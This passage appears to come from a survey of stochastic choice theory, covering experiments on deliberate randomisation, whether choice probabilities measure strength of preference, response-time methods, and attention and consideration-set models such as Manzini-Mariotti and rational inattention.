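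In their first new experiment, 103 students in Zurich faced 37 pairs of gambles four times each, at scattered points, and chose one gamble from the pair each time. Later they saw each pair once more and chose how many of the four balls in an urn would stand for the first gamble, with the rest standing for the second. If the earlier variation had been an attempt to get a preferred mixture, a person who chose three balls for the first gamble should have chosen that gamble three times out of four. In the 945 cases where someone chose a mixed urn, the earlier choices matched its proportions only 15% of the time.

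That comparison is too strict, because a person who truly wanted a three-to-one mixture and drew each of the four answers at random would match it exactly only 42% of the time. Averaged over the urns people actually chose, the figure is about 41%, still far above the observed 15%. The mismatch is also mostly in one direction, since most people who asked for a mixture had not been mixing before. Among people who wanted three balls for the gamble with the higher expected value, 71% had earlier chosen that gamble all four times, whereas random draws would produce this in 32% of cases.

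In their third experiment, 221 online participants took a paid coin flip only 4.5% of the time, but 25% of them did so at least once, compared with 29% in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment. In both experiments, a sizable minority paid to randomise, but seldom. In the third experiment, 32% of the sets of four plain repetitions contained a change of answer, so the kind of deliberate mixing people will pay for could explain only a small part of these changes.

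Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, tested whether people want the mixtures they make. For example, a participant who builds a lottery that is 70% gamble A and 30% gamble B later has to divide her choice between that lottery and A. If she wanted the 70–30 mixture, she should put all the weight on it. If the 70% reflected a noisy preference for A, she should now lean toward A, because the mixture contains some B. Of the usable answers given with a slider, 15% fitted the first prediction and 76% the second, though some could fit both.

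The 76% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second prediction is easy to satisfy. If people had divided the first choice as participants did and then moved the second slider at random, they would have fitted the prediction 69% of the time. The 15% is stronger evidence, since random movement would have produced 18%. Adeney concludes that a policymaker would usually do better to give people the option they choose most often than to reproduce their mixture. The woman with the two scores would be worse off under that policy, but few of Adeney's participants behaved like her.

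Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, repeated Agranov and Ortoleva's design with 109 students in Rome and new gambles, and again found that people varied their answers when the same question was repeated in a row. They attribute this to salience, the pull of eye-catching features. In one of their pairs, the first gamble always pays 10 or 30, while the second has twice the chance of paying 30 but a 37.5% chance of paying nothing. People varied their answers most in pairs like this, where the gamble with the best odds of the top prize had a drawback. Manghi and colleagues think people occasionally take the high-stakes gamble on purpose.

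The pattern fits other explanations too. Someone whose attention moves from the 30 to the possibility of getting nothing could rank the options differently each time, which would fit the taste reading. Manghi and colleagues play down differences in expected value, but their estimates show that people varied their choices less when those differences were larger, after controlling for the conflict between features, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues would expect.

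### Indifference, indecisiveness and experimentation

A person can also vary her choices because she has no strict preference or wants to try things. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, define these motives so that an observer can check whether choice probabilities fit each one and recover a ranking. The table applies their definitions to Mara, who chooses tea over coffee 75% of the time.

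| Motive | How she chooses | What her 75% implies |
|---|---|---|
| **Indifference** | picks at random among the options tied for best | tea and coffee tie |
| **Indecisiveness** | rules out options that are worse than another on the menu, then picks at random among the rest | neither drink ranks above the other |
| **Experimentation** | usually takes the best option, and tries lower-ranked ones less often | tea ranks above coffee |

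The test for indifference, like the first stage of the two-stage view of Luce's axiom, depends only on whether Mara ever chooses each drink, not on how often. Someone who takes tea 99% of the time would still count as indifferent, though Ok and Tserenjigmid think it more plausible that she prefers tea and occasionally slips or has a change of mood. They therefore treat each test as necessary but not sufficient. Any logit model passes the test for indifference, but the resulting ranking puts all options level. It also passes the test for experimentation, which recovers the order of the systematic utilities. The error reading would give the same ranking, but it would treat Mara's choice of coffee as a mistake rather than a sensible trial.

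An observer can sometimes tell indecisiveness from indifference. Suppose a person chooses tea over coffee half the time and tea over cocoa half the time, but always chooses coffee over cocoa. She can't be indifferent between tea and each of the others, because she would then be indifferent between coffee and cocoa too. She may be unable to compare tea with either. The observer can then say that coffee is better for her than cocoa, but has no grounds for ranking tea against them.

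Of the three motives, experimentation is the hardest to find in Agranov and Ortoleva's data. The students didn't see how any gamble turned out until the end, so they couldn't learn from trying one. Exact indifference doesn't explain why some paid for a coin flip, because a person equally happy with either gamble has no reason to pay 5 cents to let chance decide. Indecisiveness might explain it, if people will pay to avoid deciding, and about one in ten of the students who deliberately varied their choices said they wanted to hand over the decision.

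## Whether choice probabilities measure strength of preference

If Mara chooses tea over coffee 90% of the time and tea over cocoa 60% of the time, it is natural to say that her preference for tea over coffee is stronger. The logit model implies this, because it treats the log-odds, 2.2 and 0.4, as the utility gaps. For much of the twentieth century, most economists would have rejected the comparison. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, call this orthodox position ordinalism. On this view, a preference only ranks options and choices reveal only that ranking, so "I prefer tea to coffee more than I prefer tea to cocoa" has no meaning.

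### Debreu's condition and the Stanford wagers

In 1958 Debreu worked out when choice probabilities yield a cardinal utility scale, one on which differences are meaningful. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, set out the idea. Write $P(a,b)$ for the probability of choosing $a$ over $b$. The scale must give every option a number $u$ such that

$$P(a,b) \ge P(c,d) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad u(a) - u(b) \ge u(c) - u(d).$$

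The main requirement is the quadruple condition: for any four options, if $P(a,b) \ge P(c,d)$, then $P(a,c) \ge P(b,d)$. For example, if tea beats coffee 90% of the time and cocoa beats milk 60% of the time, then tea must beat cocoa at least as often as coffee beats milk. Any scale of this kind implies the condition, because $u(a) - u(b) \ge u(c) - u(d)$ rearranges to $u(a) - u(c) \ge u(b) - u(d)$.

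Debreu added two requirements that rule out gaps in the set of options. If one option beats $a$ with probability above $q$ and another with probability below $q$, some third option must beat $a$ with probability exactly $q$. And $P(a,c)$ must vary continuously with $P(a,b)$ and $P(b,c)$. Amounts of money come close to meeting these requirements, but a set of four drinks does not. When these and the earlier condition hold, the scale exists and only its zero and unit are arbitrary.

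Davidson, a philosopher, and Marschak tested some consequences on 17 students from a Stanford logic class. The students bet on dice with one nonsense syllable on three faces and a second on the rest, which they treated as fair. In a pilot study, students nearly always gave the same answer when a pair came up again, apparently because they remembered it. The experimenters therefore never repeated a pair. Each student made 319 choices over three sessions and played about a third of them for small sums.

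Some of the cards allowed a direct comparison of utility gaps. On one card, the first wager lost 6 cents or won 24, and the second won 5 cents or 13. If someone thinks the die is fair and follows expected utility, her choice of the first wager means that $u(24) + u(-6)$ is larger than $u(13) + u(5)$. So the step from 13 to 24 cents is worth more to her than the step from losing 6 to winning 5, although both steps are 11 cents.

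Davidson and Marschak had only one answer per card, so they could not estimate any probability or test the quadruple condition directly. Instead, they tested strong stochastic transitivity, which the condition implies for three options: if the probabilities of choosing $A$ over $B$ and $B$ over $C$ are both at least one half, the probability of choosing $A$ over $C$ must be at least as large as the larger of the two. Each student answered 76 triples of cards about wagers and 76 about utility gaps, and Davidson and Marschak counted how many triples formed a circle ($A$ over $B$, $B$ over $C$, and $C$ over $A$).

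| | Share of triples that form a circle |
|---|---|
| Students choosing at random | 25% |
| Expected under weak stochastic transitivity | 18.75% |
| Expected under strong stochastic transitivity | 13.75% |
| Observed, wagers | 10.4% |
| Observed, utility gaps | 10.7% |

The two expected figures assume that all the probabilities a condition allows are equally likely. On this test, 15 of the 17 students satisfied strong transitivity for wagers, and 15 did so for gaps. But a student who always followed a fixed ranking would have produced no circles, and all her choice probabilities would be 0 or 1. The small number of circles is therefore good evidence that the students were not guessing, but hardly any evidence that larger probabilities go with larger differences in utility.

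### One more dollar

Davidson and Marschak noted that their own definition implies equal utility gaps wherever choice probabilities are equal. A person will always take 6 cents over 5 cents and $5,000 over nothing, so those two gaps should be equal, which they called "intuitively absurd". They suggested setting aside choices that people make every time.

That would not remove the problem, because it also arises when no choice is certain. Suppose someone is torn between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome and chooses each half the time. Offered Paris with an extra dollar or Paris without it, she takes the dollar 99% of the time, because she would turn it down only by mistake. Paris and Rome are level on the scale, so she should also choose Paris with the dollar over Rome 99% of the time. In fact the dollar would barely change how often she chooses Paris over Rome, perhaps raising it to 51%.

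The statistician L. J. Savage made the same point with a boy who cannot decide between a pony and a bicycle. Offering him the same bicycle with a bell doesn't help him decide, though he immediately takes it over the plain one. The utility gap between the two bicycles must equal the gap between the better bicycle and the pony plus the gap between the pony and the plain bicycle. If choice probabilities measure utility gaps, the two gaps involving the pony are near zero, so they cannot add up to the large gap implied by his immediate choice between the bicycles.

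So a probability close to one may show only that a comparison is easy, and a probability near one half is possible even when there are large considerations on both sides. The woman who takes Rome may lose a great deal if Paris was the better trip for her. *Is Complexity the Problem* makes this point about choosing health insurance or a job, where the loss from a mistake can be far larger than a model based only on utility gaps would imply.

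Baccelli and Mongin conclude that choice probabilities do not represent differences in preference. In addition to Savage's case, they argue that a theorem like Debreu's shows only that some scale reproduces the order of the probabilities. Mara's probabilities of 90% and 60% fit utility gaps of 2.2 and 0.4, but they fit Luce's numbers equally well, with ratios of 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. Her choices give no reason to treat the difference, rather than the ratio, as the measure of how much she cares.

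They also think it strange to attribute a precise ordering of preference gaps to people when the theory is meant for those who lack a stable ranking or fail to act on it. That argument is weaker against the error reading, since someone with a fixed ranking and definite intensities could make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Savage's case is harder to answer because it predicts choices that an experimenter can look for.

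Baccelli and Mongin do accept another way to learn about strength of preference from choices, which Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet proposed in 1955. A woman who owns a toaster and a floor waxer can trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If both trades are improvements, her choice shows which improvement is larger, without any probabilities.

### Separating value from ease of comparison

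Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo found Savage's pattern in 1969 in a task with right answers. They showed Michigan prison inmates pairs of rectangles and asked which was larger. In one set of three, two rectangles had equal areas but different shapes, and the third was slightly larger. The inmates picked the larger rectangle 85% of the time when the other had a similar shape and 67% when the shapes differed more. The difference in area was the same in both cases, so only the ease of the comparison had changed.

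He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, study a formula that gives ease of comparison its own term:

$$P(a,b) = F\!\left(\frac{u(a) - u(b)}{d(a,b)}\right).$$

Here $F$ is an increasing curve such as the logistic, and $d(a,b)$ is a distance that measures how different the two options are in kind. With the logistic curve, the 85% and 67% become ratios of 1.73 and 0.71. The gap in area is the same, so the rectangles with different shapes are about 2.4 times as far apart. For the trips, the dollar adds very little utility, but the two Paris trips are so close together that the ratio is still large. Thurstone's full law is a special case in which the distance is the standard deviation of the difference between the two processes.

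The formula has a testable consequence. Suppose $A$ beats $B$ and $B$ beats $C$, with utility gaps $g_1$ and $g_2$ and distances $d_1$ and $d_2$. The gap between $A$ and $C$ is $g_1 + g_2$. The distance between them is at most $d_1 + d_2$, because going through $B$ can't be a shortcut. The ratio for $A$ and $C$ is therefore at least

$$\frac{g_1 + g_2}{d_1 + d_2},$$

which always lies between $g_1/d_1$ and $g_2/d_2$. So $A$ must beat $C$ at least as often as the smaller of the other two probabilities. He and Natenzon call a slightly stricter version moderate transitivity, and prove that it is the only restriction the formula places on choices from pairs.

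If $A$ beats $B$ 60% of the time and $B$ beats $C$ 80% of the time, strong transitivity requires $A$ to beat $C$ more than 80% of the time, moderate transitivity more than 60%, and weak transitivity more than 50%. Real choices often meet the moderate standard but not the strong one. Female túngara frogs, for example, chose one male's call over a second 63% of the time, the second over a third 84%, and the first over the third 69%.

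He and Natenzon use the name "strength of preference" for the whole ratio of utility gap to distance, not for the gap alone. An analyst needs the ratio to predict a choice, while the gap determines how much a person loses by getting the worse option. Pair choices alone do not determine the gap, since doubling every gap and every distance leaves all the ratios unchanged. *Random Choice and Differentiation* (He and Natenzon 2023) shows that when the options have recorded attributes and utility is a weighted sum of them, an analyst can use pair choices to separate differences in quality from differences in variety. The two are still measured in different units. To put them on one scale, the analyst needs an attribute, such as price, that changes an option's utility without making it any easier or harder to compare.

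Pooled data bring in a further complication, because differences between people can look like difficulty. *Is Complexity the Problem* takes an example from a snack experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% and KitKat over fruit snacks 61%. Strong transitivity would require the last figure to be at least 84%, so KitKats and fruit snacks may seem hard to compare. But the figures also fit a population in which nobody hesitates:

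| Ranking, best first | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks | 58% |
| fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's | 3% |

In this experiment and in another on judging images, differences between people explained the failures of strong transitivity better than difficulty of comparison did. But differences between people cannot explain every failure. For example, if the three figures were 90%, 90% and 60%, no mix of people whose choices depend only on utility gaps could produce them.

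### Why more risk aversion can mean more gambling

Strength of preference also causes trouble when economists estimate attitudes to risk. A person might choose between $5 for sure and a coin toss that pays $2 or $10. A common formula gives $x$ dollars a utility of $x^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$, or $\ln x$ when $\gamma$ is 1. Someone with a $\gamma$ of 0 cares only about the average prize, and a larger $\gamma$ means more risk aversion. Anyone with a $\gamma$ above about 0.65 prefers the $5.

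The table shows the effect of adding logit errors to utility, with a scale of 0.05 (third column), and to certainty equivalents, with a scale of $1 (last column). A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure sum that the person thinks is exactly as good as the gamble.

| $\gamma$ | Certainty equivalent of the toss | Takes the $5, errors in utility | Takes the $5, errors in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
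| 0 | $6.00 | 0% | 27% |
| 1 | $4.47 | 90% | 63% |
| 2 | $3.33 | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | $2.77 | 71% | 90% |
| 5 | $2.38 | 54% | 93% |

When the errors are added to utility, the person with a $\gamma$ of 5 takes the coin toss 46% of the time, compared with 10% for the person with a $\gamma$ of 1. Yet the person with a $\gamma$ of 5 would swap the toss for as little as $2.38. She takes it so often because the utility formula gives smaller numbers as $\gamma$ grows, so the utility gap between the $5 and the toss falls from 0.11 to 0.007 while the errors stay the same size. The smaller gap doesn't show that she cares less, because multiplying all her utilities by 1,000 would leave her preferences unchanged.

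Wilcox raised this kind of problem in 2011. Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester also raised it in 2018, and they recommended drawing $\gamma$ at random on each occasion instead. The person then takes the $5 whenever her draw is above 0.65, and shifting her draws upward can only make that more frequent. On this taste reading, the probability measures how often she prefers the $5, regardless of how strong the preference is each time.

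Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, accept the criticism of errors in utility but think its demands go too far. In some pairs of gambles, the most risk-averse people prefer the safer gamble less strongly than moderately risk-averse people do. For example, one gamble might be a coin toss for $2 or $10, and the other a riskier version that replaces the $10 with an even chance of $6 or $14. To someone with a risk aversion $\gamma$ of 0, the two are equally good. With a $\gamma$ of 1, the simple toss is worth 19 cents more. With a $\gamma$ of 5, it is worth only a third of a cent more, because she judges both gambles almost entirely by the $2 they have in common. If choice probabilities are to reflect strength of preference, her probability of choosing the simple toss should be closer to one half.

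Keffert and Schweizer therefore require the probability of choosing the safer option to rise with risk aversion only where the preference for it, measured in money, also rises. Adding errors to certainty equivalents meets this standard when one option is a sure sum, as in the last column of the table, or when adding the same amount to every prize never changes the person's attitude to risk. The formula used here lacks that property, and with two risky gambles the method can still fail the standard badly. Keffert and Schweizer offer a more general model, which adds the errors to the amount of money that would make each option as good as the best one.

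### What response times add

As in the example of the urn by the door, most choices can go to the less preferred drink when the noise favors it. This can happen even when the noise averages zero. Let $D$ be the utility of tea minus the utility of coffee on a given morning. Suppose $D$ is $+1$ on 75% of Mara's mornings and $-5$ on the other 25%. She takes tea three times out of four, but the average of $D$ is $0.75 - 1.25 = -0.5$, so coffee has the higher average utility. Logit and probit rule this out because in both models $D$ is distributed symmetrically around its average.

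Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, replace that assumption with the well-established fact that people choose faster when the options are further apart. People take less time to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are far apart, and the same holds for choices between colors and between gambles. If the rule applies to Mara, she chooses coffee quickly, on the mornings when she craves it, and tea slowly.

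Let $p$ be tea's share of her choices, and let $F_T(t)$ and $F_C(t)$ be the shares of her tea choices and coffee choices that she makes within $t$ seconds. The theorem states that tea has at least as high an average utility as coffee if, for every $t$,

$$(1-p)\,F_C(t) \le p\,F_T(t).$$

In other words, whatever time limit we pick, she has made at least as many tea choices as coffee choices within it. The proof is short. A choice made within $t$ seconds is one where $D$ is further from zero than some amount $v$. The condition therefore means that, for every $v$, $D$ is at least as likely to be above $v$ as below $-v$. The average of $D$ is

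$$\int_0^\infty \big[P(D > v) - P(D < -v)\big]\,dv,$$

and it cannot be negative if the bracket never is. In the example, all the quick choices are coffee, so the condition fails and the method leaves the question open.

If $D$ is symmetric, we can also use response times to compare the sizes of gaps. Let $m$ be tea's average advantage over another drink. By symmetry, $D$ is above $2m$ as often as it is below zero, which is $1-p$ of the time. Mara chooses tea fastest when $D$ is above $2m$, and these choices make up a fraction $(1-p)/p$ of all her tea choices. So the response time at that percentile is the time she takes when the gap is exactly $2m$, and a shorter time means a larger $m$.

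She chooses tea over coffee 90% of the time, so the relevant percentile is the 11th. For tea over cocoa, which she chooses 60% of the time, it is the 67th. Suppose these are 0.9 and 0.7 seconds. Tea's average advantage is then larger over cocoa than over coffee, although she chooses it less consistently over cocoa, perhaps because her liking for cocoa varies widely. So she prefers coffee to cocoa on average, whereas under logit the 90% and 60% would imply that she prefers cocoa.

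If the noise also has the same distribution in every pair, the two sets of choices involving tea are enough to predict how often she would choose coffee over cocoa. The published version, *Time will tell* (2021), reports that applying its tools gives "remarkable prediction accuracy". The method also recovers every preference correctly when the data come from a logit, probit or drift-diffusion model, so an analyst who believes in one of these models loses nothing by using it.

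The first result is more secure than the percentile comparison. It compares choices within a single pair, so it needs only larger gaps to make for faster choices in that pair. The percentile comparison needs the relation between gap and time to be the same in both pairs, and the Paris and Rome example suggests that this may fail. A person may choose slowly between the two trips because they are hard to compare, even if one is much better for her. Her slowness would then make the gap look small, just as her choice probabilities do.

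Brain activity is another possible measure of strength of preference that doesn't depend on choices, but so far it is a crude one. *Neural Random Utility* (Webb, Levy and colleagues, 2019) reanalyzed an experiment that scanned people while they looked at 20 consumer goods, one at a time, and later had them choose between the goods in every pair. They chose the good that had produced more activity 56% of the time overall, and 83% of the time when the two goods were furthest apart in the ranking by activity. This supports a link between gaps in value and consistency of choice. But the measurement error was so large that the scans predicted choices barely as well as prices and quality ratings did.

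### Comparing one person with another

None of these methods shows that Omar, who chooses tea over coffee 90% of the time, prefers tea more strongly than Mara, who chooses it 75% of the time. Their random terms may differ in spread, one of them may find the two drinks easier to compare, and either may be randomizing on purpose. Response times would show whose preference is stronger only if both took the same time to choose when the utility gap was the same, and Omar may simply respond faster in general.

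Assuming that everyone's errors have the same spread can badly distort comparisons between people. Keffert and Schweizer estimated individual risk aversion from an earlier experiment by adding errors to utility. When they assumed a common spread, the estimates fell within a narrow range. When they let the spread differ between people, the estimates mostly agreed with those from other models.

We could ask Mara and Omar what each would pay to swap coffee for tea, which at least puts their answers in the same unit. Mara might offer 50 cents and Omar $1, but if Omar is richer, his dollar could be the smaller sacrifice.

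The share of a group that chooses an option is even less informative about strength of preference. If 90% of an office chooses tea, those people may prefer it only slightly, while the other 10% strongly dislike it.

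## Attention and consideration sets as the source of randomness

A person can also take the drink she likes less because she never noticed the one she likes more. Economists and marketing researchers call the available options that a chooser notices or weighs her consideration set. In consideration-set models, her ranking stays fixed and she always takes the best option in the set. Her choices vary because she notices different options on different occasions. This is an error reading that specifies how the errors arise, so it can be used to predict how her choices change with the menu.

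### Choosing the best of what one notices

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, give each option $x$ a fixed probability $\gamma(x)$ that the chooser notices it, whatever else she notices. She chooses $x$ when she notices it and misses everything she likes better:

$$P_A(x) = \gamma(x)\prod_{y \in A,\; y \succ x}\big(1-\gamma(y)\big),$$

where $y \succ x$ means that she ranks $y$ above $x$. If she notices nothing, she takes nothing.

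Suppose Mara's supermarket keeps jasmine tea on the top shelf and black tea at eye level. She prefers jasmine but notices it on only 30% of her visits, while she notices black tea on 90%. She buys jasmine whenever she notices it, so on 30% of visits. She buys black tea when she notices it and misses the jasmine, which is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. On the other 7% of visits she buys neither. A logit model fitted to these shares would give black tea a utility 0.74 higher than jasmine's, the reverse of her ranking.

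Taking one tea off the shelf exposes the ranking.

| On the shelf | Buys jasmine | Buys black | Buys nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 30% | 63% | 7% |
| black only | – | 90% | 10% |
| jasmine only | 30% | – | 70% |

If jasmine is removed, black tea's share rises, because Mara now buys it on visits when she would have bought jasmine. If black tea is removed, jasmine's share stays at 30%, because she ranks black tea lower and never buys it when she notices jasmine. Under logit, removing black tea would raise jasmine's share to 81%. Manzini and Mariotti prove that their rule is the only one in which, for any two options, removing one affects the other's share but not the reverse, and the proportional effect doesn't depend on what else is on the menu. Choices from every menu uniquely determine both the ranking and the noticing probabilities.

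The model can also produce cycles like the hiring committee's from one person with one ranking. In Manzini and Mariotti's example, a person ranks $A$ above $B$ above $C$ and notices them with probabilities of 4/9, 1/2 and 9/10, respectively. She chooses $A$ more often than $B$ (44% to 28%) and $B$ more often than $C$ (50% to 45%), but $C$ more often than $A$ (50% to 44%). Symmetric errors cannot produce this cycle, but inattention can because it favors options that are easier to notice.

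### What the shares leave open

Manzini and Mariotti point out that varying tastes could produce exactly the same shares. Perhaps Mara always sees both teas but is in the mood for jasmine on 30% of visits and for black tea on 90%, and buys her favorite among those she is in the mood for. The two accounts differ in how a diner would react if a waiter mistakenly brought her a better dish than the one she ordered. She would be pleased if she had overlooked it on the menu and annoyed if she wasn't in the mood for it.

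The ranking also depends on the noticing probabilities staying the same from menu to menu. If they can change freely, any ranking fits any shares in which every option has some chance of being chosen. A shop would break the assumption if it filled the gap left by the black tea with a second row of jasmine, because the jasmine would become easier to notice.

The option of buying nothing also helps identify which tea the shopper prefers. If a shopper who notices neither tea keeps looking until she notices one, the 30% and 63% become 32% and 68%. Someone who prefers black tea and notices each tea about half the time would produce the same split.

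With only two options, an observer who knows how unequal attention is can correct for it. *Quantile restrictions, revealed rankings, and the limits of multinomial choice* (2026) derives the correction for a population in which some people see only one option. Suppose 30% of shoppers see only the black tea, 10% see only the jasmine and 60% see both. If those who see both split evenly, black tea gets 60% of sales, so its share must exceed 60% before we can conclude that most people prefer it. The observer can use price changes to find out how many shoppers see only one tea. If the shop made jasmine almost free, everyone who saw both would take it, and black tea's share would fall to 30%, the proportion of shoppers who see only black tea.

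### Attention without a formula

Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *A Random Attention Model*, assume much less about how people notice things. They keep the fixed ranking and impose a single condition, monotonic attention. Let $\mu(T \mid S)$ be the probability that the consideration set is exactly $T$ when the menu is $S$. For any option $a$ on the menu that is not in $T$,

$$\mu(T \mid S) \le \mu(T \mid S - a).$$

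Consideration sets compete for the chooser's attention, so removing an option that is not in a set can't make her less likely to consider exactly that set. Manzini and Mariotti's rule meets this condition, as does a chooser who reads only the first page of search results.

Under this condition, an observer can infer that $a$ ranks above $b$ if removing $b$ makes $a$ *less* likely to be chosen. When the decision maker chooses $a$, she has either noticed $b$ too or missed it. Removing $b$ cannot reduce how often she chooses $a$ without noticing $b$. So if $a$'s share falls, she must sometimes have noticed $b$ and still chosen $a$, which means she ranks $a$ above $b$.

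Cattaneo and colleagues prove that nothing else reveals a ranking, apart from what follows by transitivity. Removing a tea from Mara's shelf never lowers the other's share, so they would infer no ranking from the table above, or from any other frequencies that a random utility model can produce. Suppose a person notices only one option each time and takes it. Each option's share is then the chance that she notices it, and monotonic attention requires only that this chance doesn't fall when another option is removed, which is true in every random utility model. Her ranking never affects her choices, so any ranking fits. Data that pass the Block–Marschak test therefore can't distinguish a population with varied tastes from one in which everybody has the same ranking but notices different things.

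Stronger assumptions about attention yield stronger conclusions, but those conclusions may be false. Cattaneo and colleagues describe a customer who ranks three products $CAB$, from best to worst, and looks for them online. She does most of her searches on an engine that lists $B$ first, then $A$, then $C$, and shows one result on her phone, two on her tablet and three on her laptop. For the rest she uses a second engine, which shows her $A$ and $C$ together when both are available. Her purchases are as follows.

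| On offer | Buys $A$ | Buys $B$ | Buys $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$, $B$, $C$ | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| $A$, $B$ | 85% | 15% | – |
| $A$, $C$ | 15% | – | 85% |
| $B$, $C$ | – | 30% | 70% |

In the logit attention model, due to Richard Brady and John Rehbeck, every possible consideration set has a weight, and the chooser considers a set with a probability proportional to its weight. That model fits every number in the table, and it implies that her ranking is $ABC$, with her favorite product last. Monotonic attention alone supports one conclusion, that she ranks $A$ above $B$, because $A$'s share drops from 50% to 15% when $B$ disappears. That is correct. (On her tablet, $B$ had been pushing $C$ off the screen.)

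An observer can sometimes learn about a person's preferences without seeing her choices from every menu. *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026) restates Cattaneo and colleagues' test for that case. Suppose a person takes tea 60% of the time from tea, coffee and cocoa, and coffee 60% of the time from tea, coffee and milk. If she ranked cocoa above tea, removing cocoa could not lower tea's share, and if she ranked milk above coffee, removing milk could not lower coffee's share. If both were true, tea and coffee would each get at least 60% when only those two were on offer, which is impossible. So she must rank tea above cocoa or coffee above milk, though we can't tell which.

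### Costly information and the logit formula

Inattention can also be a matter of degree. A shopper may see every bottle of wine on the shelf without knowing which one she would enjoy, and finding out takes effort. Matejka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, show that her choices follow the logit formula if she spends that effort as well as possible, even though her tastes never vary.

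Each option $i$ has a true payoff $v_i$, which the decision maker doesn't know. She has beliefs about the payoffs and can ask questions before choosing. The cost of information is $\lambda$ times the expected fall in entropy, a measure of how uncertain she is. If she asks yes-or-no questions, this cost is proportional to the expected number of questions.

She gains nothing by distinguishing between two findings that lead to the same choice, so the best plan has one finding for each option she might choose. We can then skip the questions and describe the plan by $P_i(v)$, the probability that she ends up with option $i$ when the payoffs are $v$. Let $P_i^0$ be the average of $P_i(v)$ over everything she thinks possible, which is her probability of choosing $i$ before she looks into anything. She maximizes

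$$\mathrm{E}\Big[\sum_i v_i P_i(v)\Big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{E}\Big[\sum_i P_i(v)\ln\frac{P_i(v)}{P_i^0}\Big].$$

The first term is the payoff she expects and the second is the cost of her information. Raising $P_i(v)$ slightly adds $v_i$ to the payoff and $\lambda\ln\big(P_i(v)/P_i^0\big)$ to the cost. At the best plan, the difference between the two must be the same for every option she might choose, or she could do better by moving some probability from one option to another. Solving for $P_i(v)$ and making the probabilities add up to one gives

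$$P_i(v) = \frac{P_i^0\,e^{v_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j P_j^0\,e^{v_j/\lambda}}.$$

If the options look alike to her beforehand, the $P^0$ terms are all equal and cancel, leaving the ordinary logit formula with $\lambda$ as the scale.

On this account, if shoppers choose the better of two wines 75% of the time, it is better by 1.1 times the cost of information. If clearer labels halved that cost, the share would rise to 90%. Choosing the worse wine is a mistake, but the information needed to avoid such mistakes would cost the shopper more than she would gain from avoiding them.

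A plain logit fit gives misleading utilities when the options don't look alike beforehand. If she chooses red 80% of the time before learning anything, she will still choose it 80% of the time on days when the two wines are equally good. An analyst fitting plain logit would then report a utility gap of 1.4 where none exists.

Matějka and McKay also avoid Debreu's objection to Luce's formula, since a person who knows that two buses are equally fast ignores one of them. They acknowledge that the result depends on measuring the cost by entropy. The plain logit case also requires that the person can't tell the options apart at the start, which fits a shopper facing unfamiliar wines better than Mara, who knows what tea and coffee taste like.

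### Making the same options harder to consider

If choices depend on attention, making the same options harder or easier to evaluate should change those choices without changing tastes. Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2023), in *Random Utility and Limited Consideration*, used this idea in an online experiment. They offered 2,135 people menus drawn from five lotteries, with a sure payment of 12 tokens always available and already selected. People had to work out each lottery's prizes from additions and subtractions, which were long, medium or short. The sure payment needed no arithmetic. Each person saw the same menu at all three levels of difficulty, and the experiment covered every possible menu, yielding 12,297 choices.

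The harder the arithmetic, the more often people took the sure payment. *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports the tests at each level. Random utility fitted the choices at the easiest and hardest levels, and the evidence against it at the middle level was weak. But no single distribution of rankings fitted all three levels together (p < 0.002), although the underlying lotteries were the same. Logit attention with varied but stable attitudes to risk did fit them together (p = 0.66).

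The rejection of random utility is the stronger finding, because logit attention gives a separate weight to every subset of the five lotteries and so can fit many patterns of choice. With only the hardest version, the researchers could not have told whether the people who took the 12 tokens preferred a sure thing, as random utility would imply, or had not looked at anything else, as logit attention would imply.

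Aguiar and colleagues estimate that inattention led 24% of people to choose a worse option than they could have at the hardest level, 17% at the middle level and 4% at the easiest. These estimates don't account for the effort of doing the arithmetic, and people who earned about a dollar for the whole session may have been right to skip it.

Even this experiment needed restrictions on attention. Aguiar and colleagues prove that if both rankings and consideration sets can vary without limit, the model fits any choice frequencies. *A Random Attention and Utility Model* (Kashaev and Aguiar 2021) lets both vary but remains testable because it assumes monotonic attention and a stable distribution of rankings.

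### Insurance plans and deductibles

Outside the laboratory, researchers can seldom remove options or make them harder to understand. Some use surveys or eye-tracking to find out what people considered, but a person can look at a product without considering it. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, use price changes instead.

Suppose a person has an insurance plan and could switch to others. If she compares every plan, only the price differences matter, so a $100 increase in the price of her own plan should make her exactly as likely to switch as a $100 cut in the price of all the others. If she ignores the market until her own plan becomes bad enough, she will respond to the increase but not to the cuts. Researchers can infer how often people pay attention from the size of this asymmetry. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested the method in a laboratory,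 where participants chose from known subsets of ten goods. Using only the choices and prices, they accurately recovered how often each good had been available.

They then applied it to Medicare Part D, the American prescription drug insurance program, in which more than 90% of members keep their plan from one year to the next. Members might stay because switching is a nuisance or because they don't look at other plans. They found a high degree of inattention, along with real difficulty in getting used to a new plan, which affects whether moving people to cheaper plans would help them.

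The method relies on particular models of attention, such as one in which people either ignore the market or compare everything. It also attributes the whole asymmetry to inattention, though someone who studies every plan but resents a price increase more than she welcomes an equal saving would produce a similar pattern.

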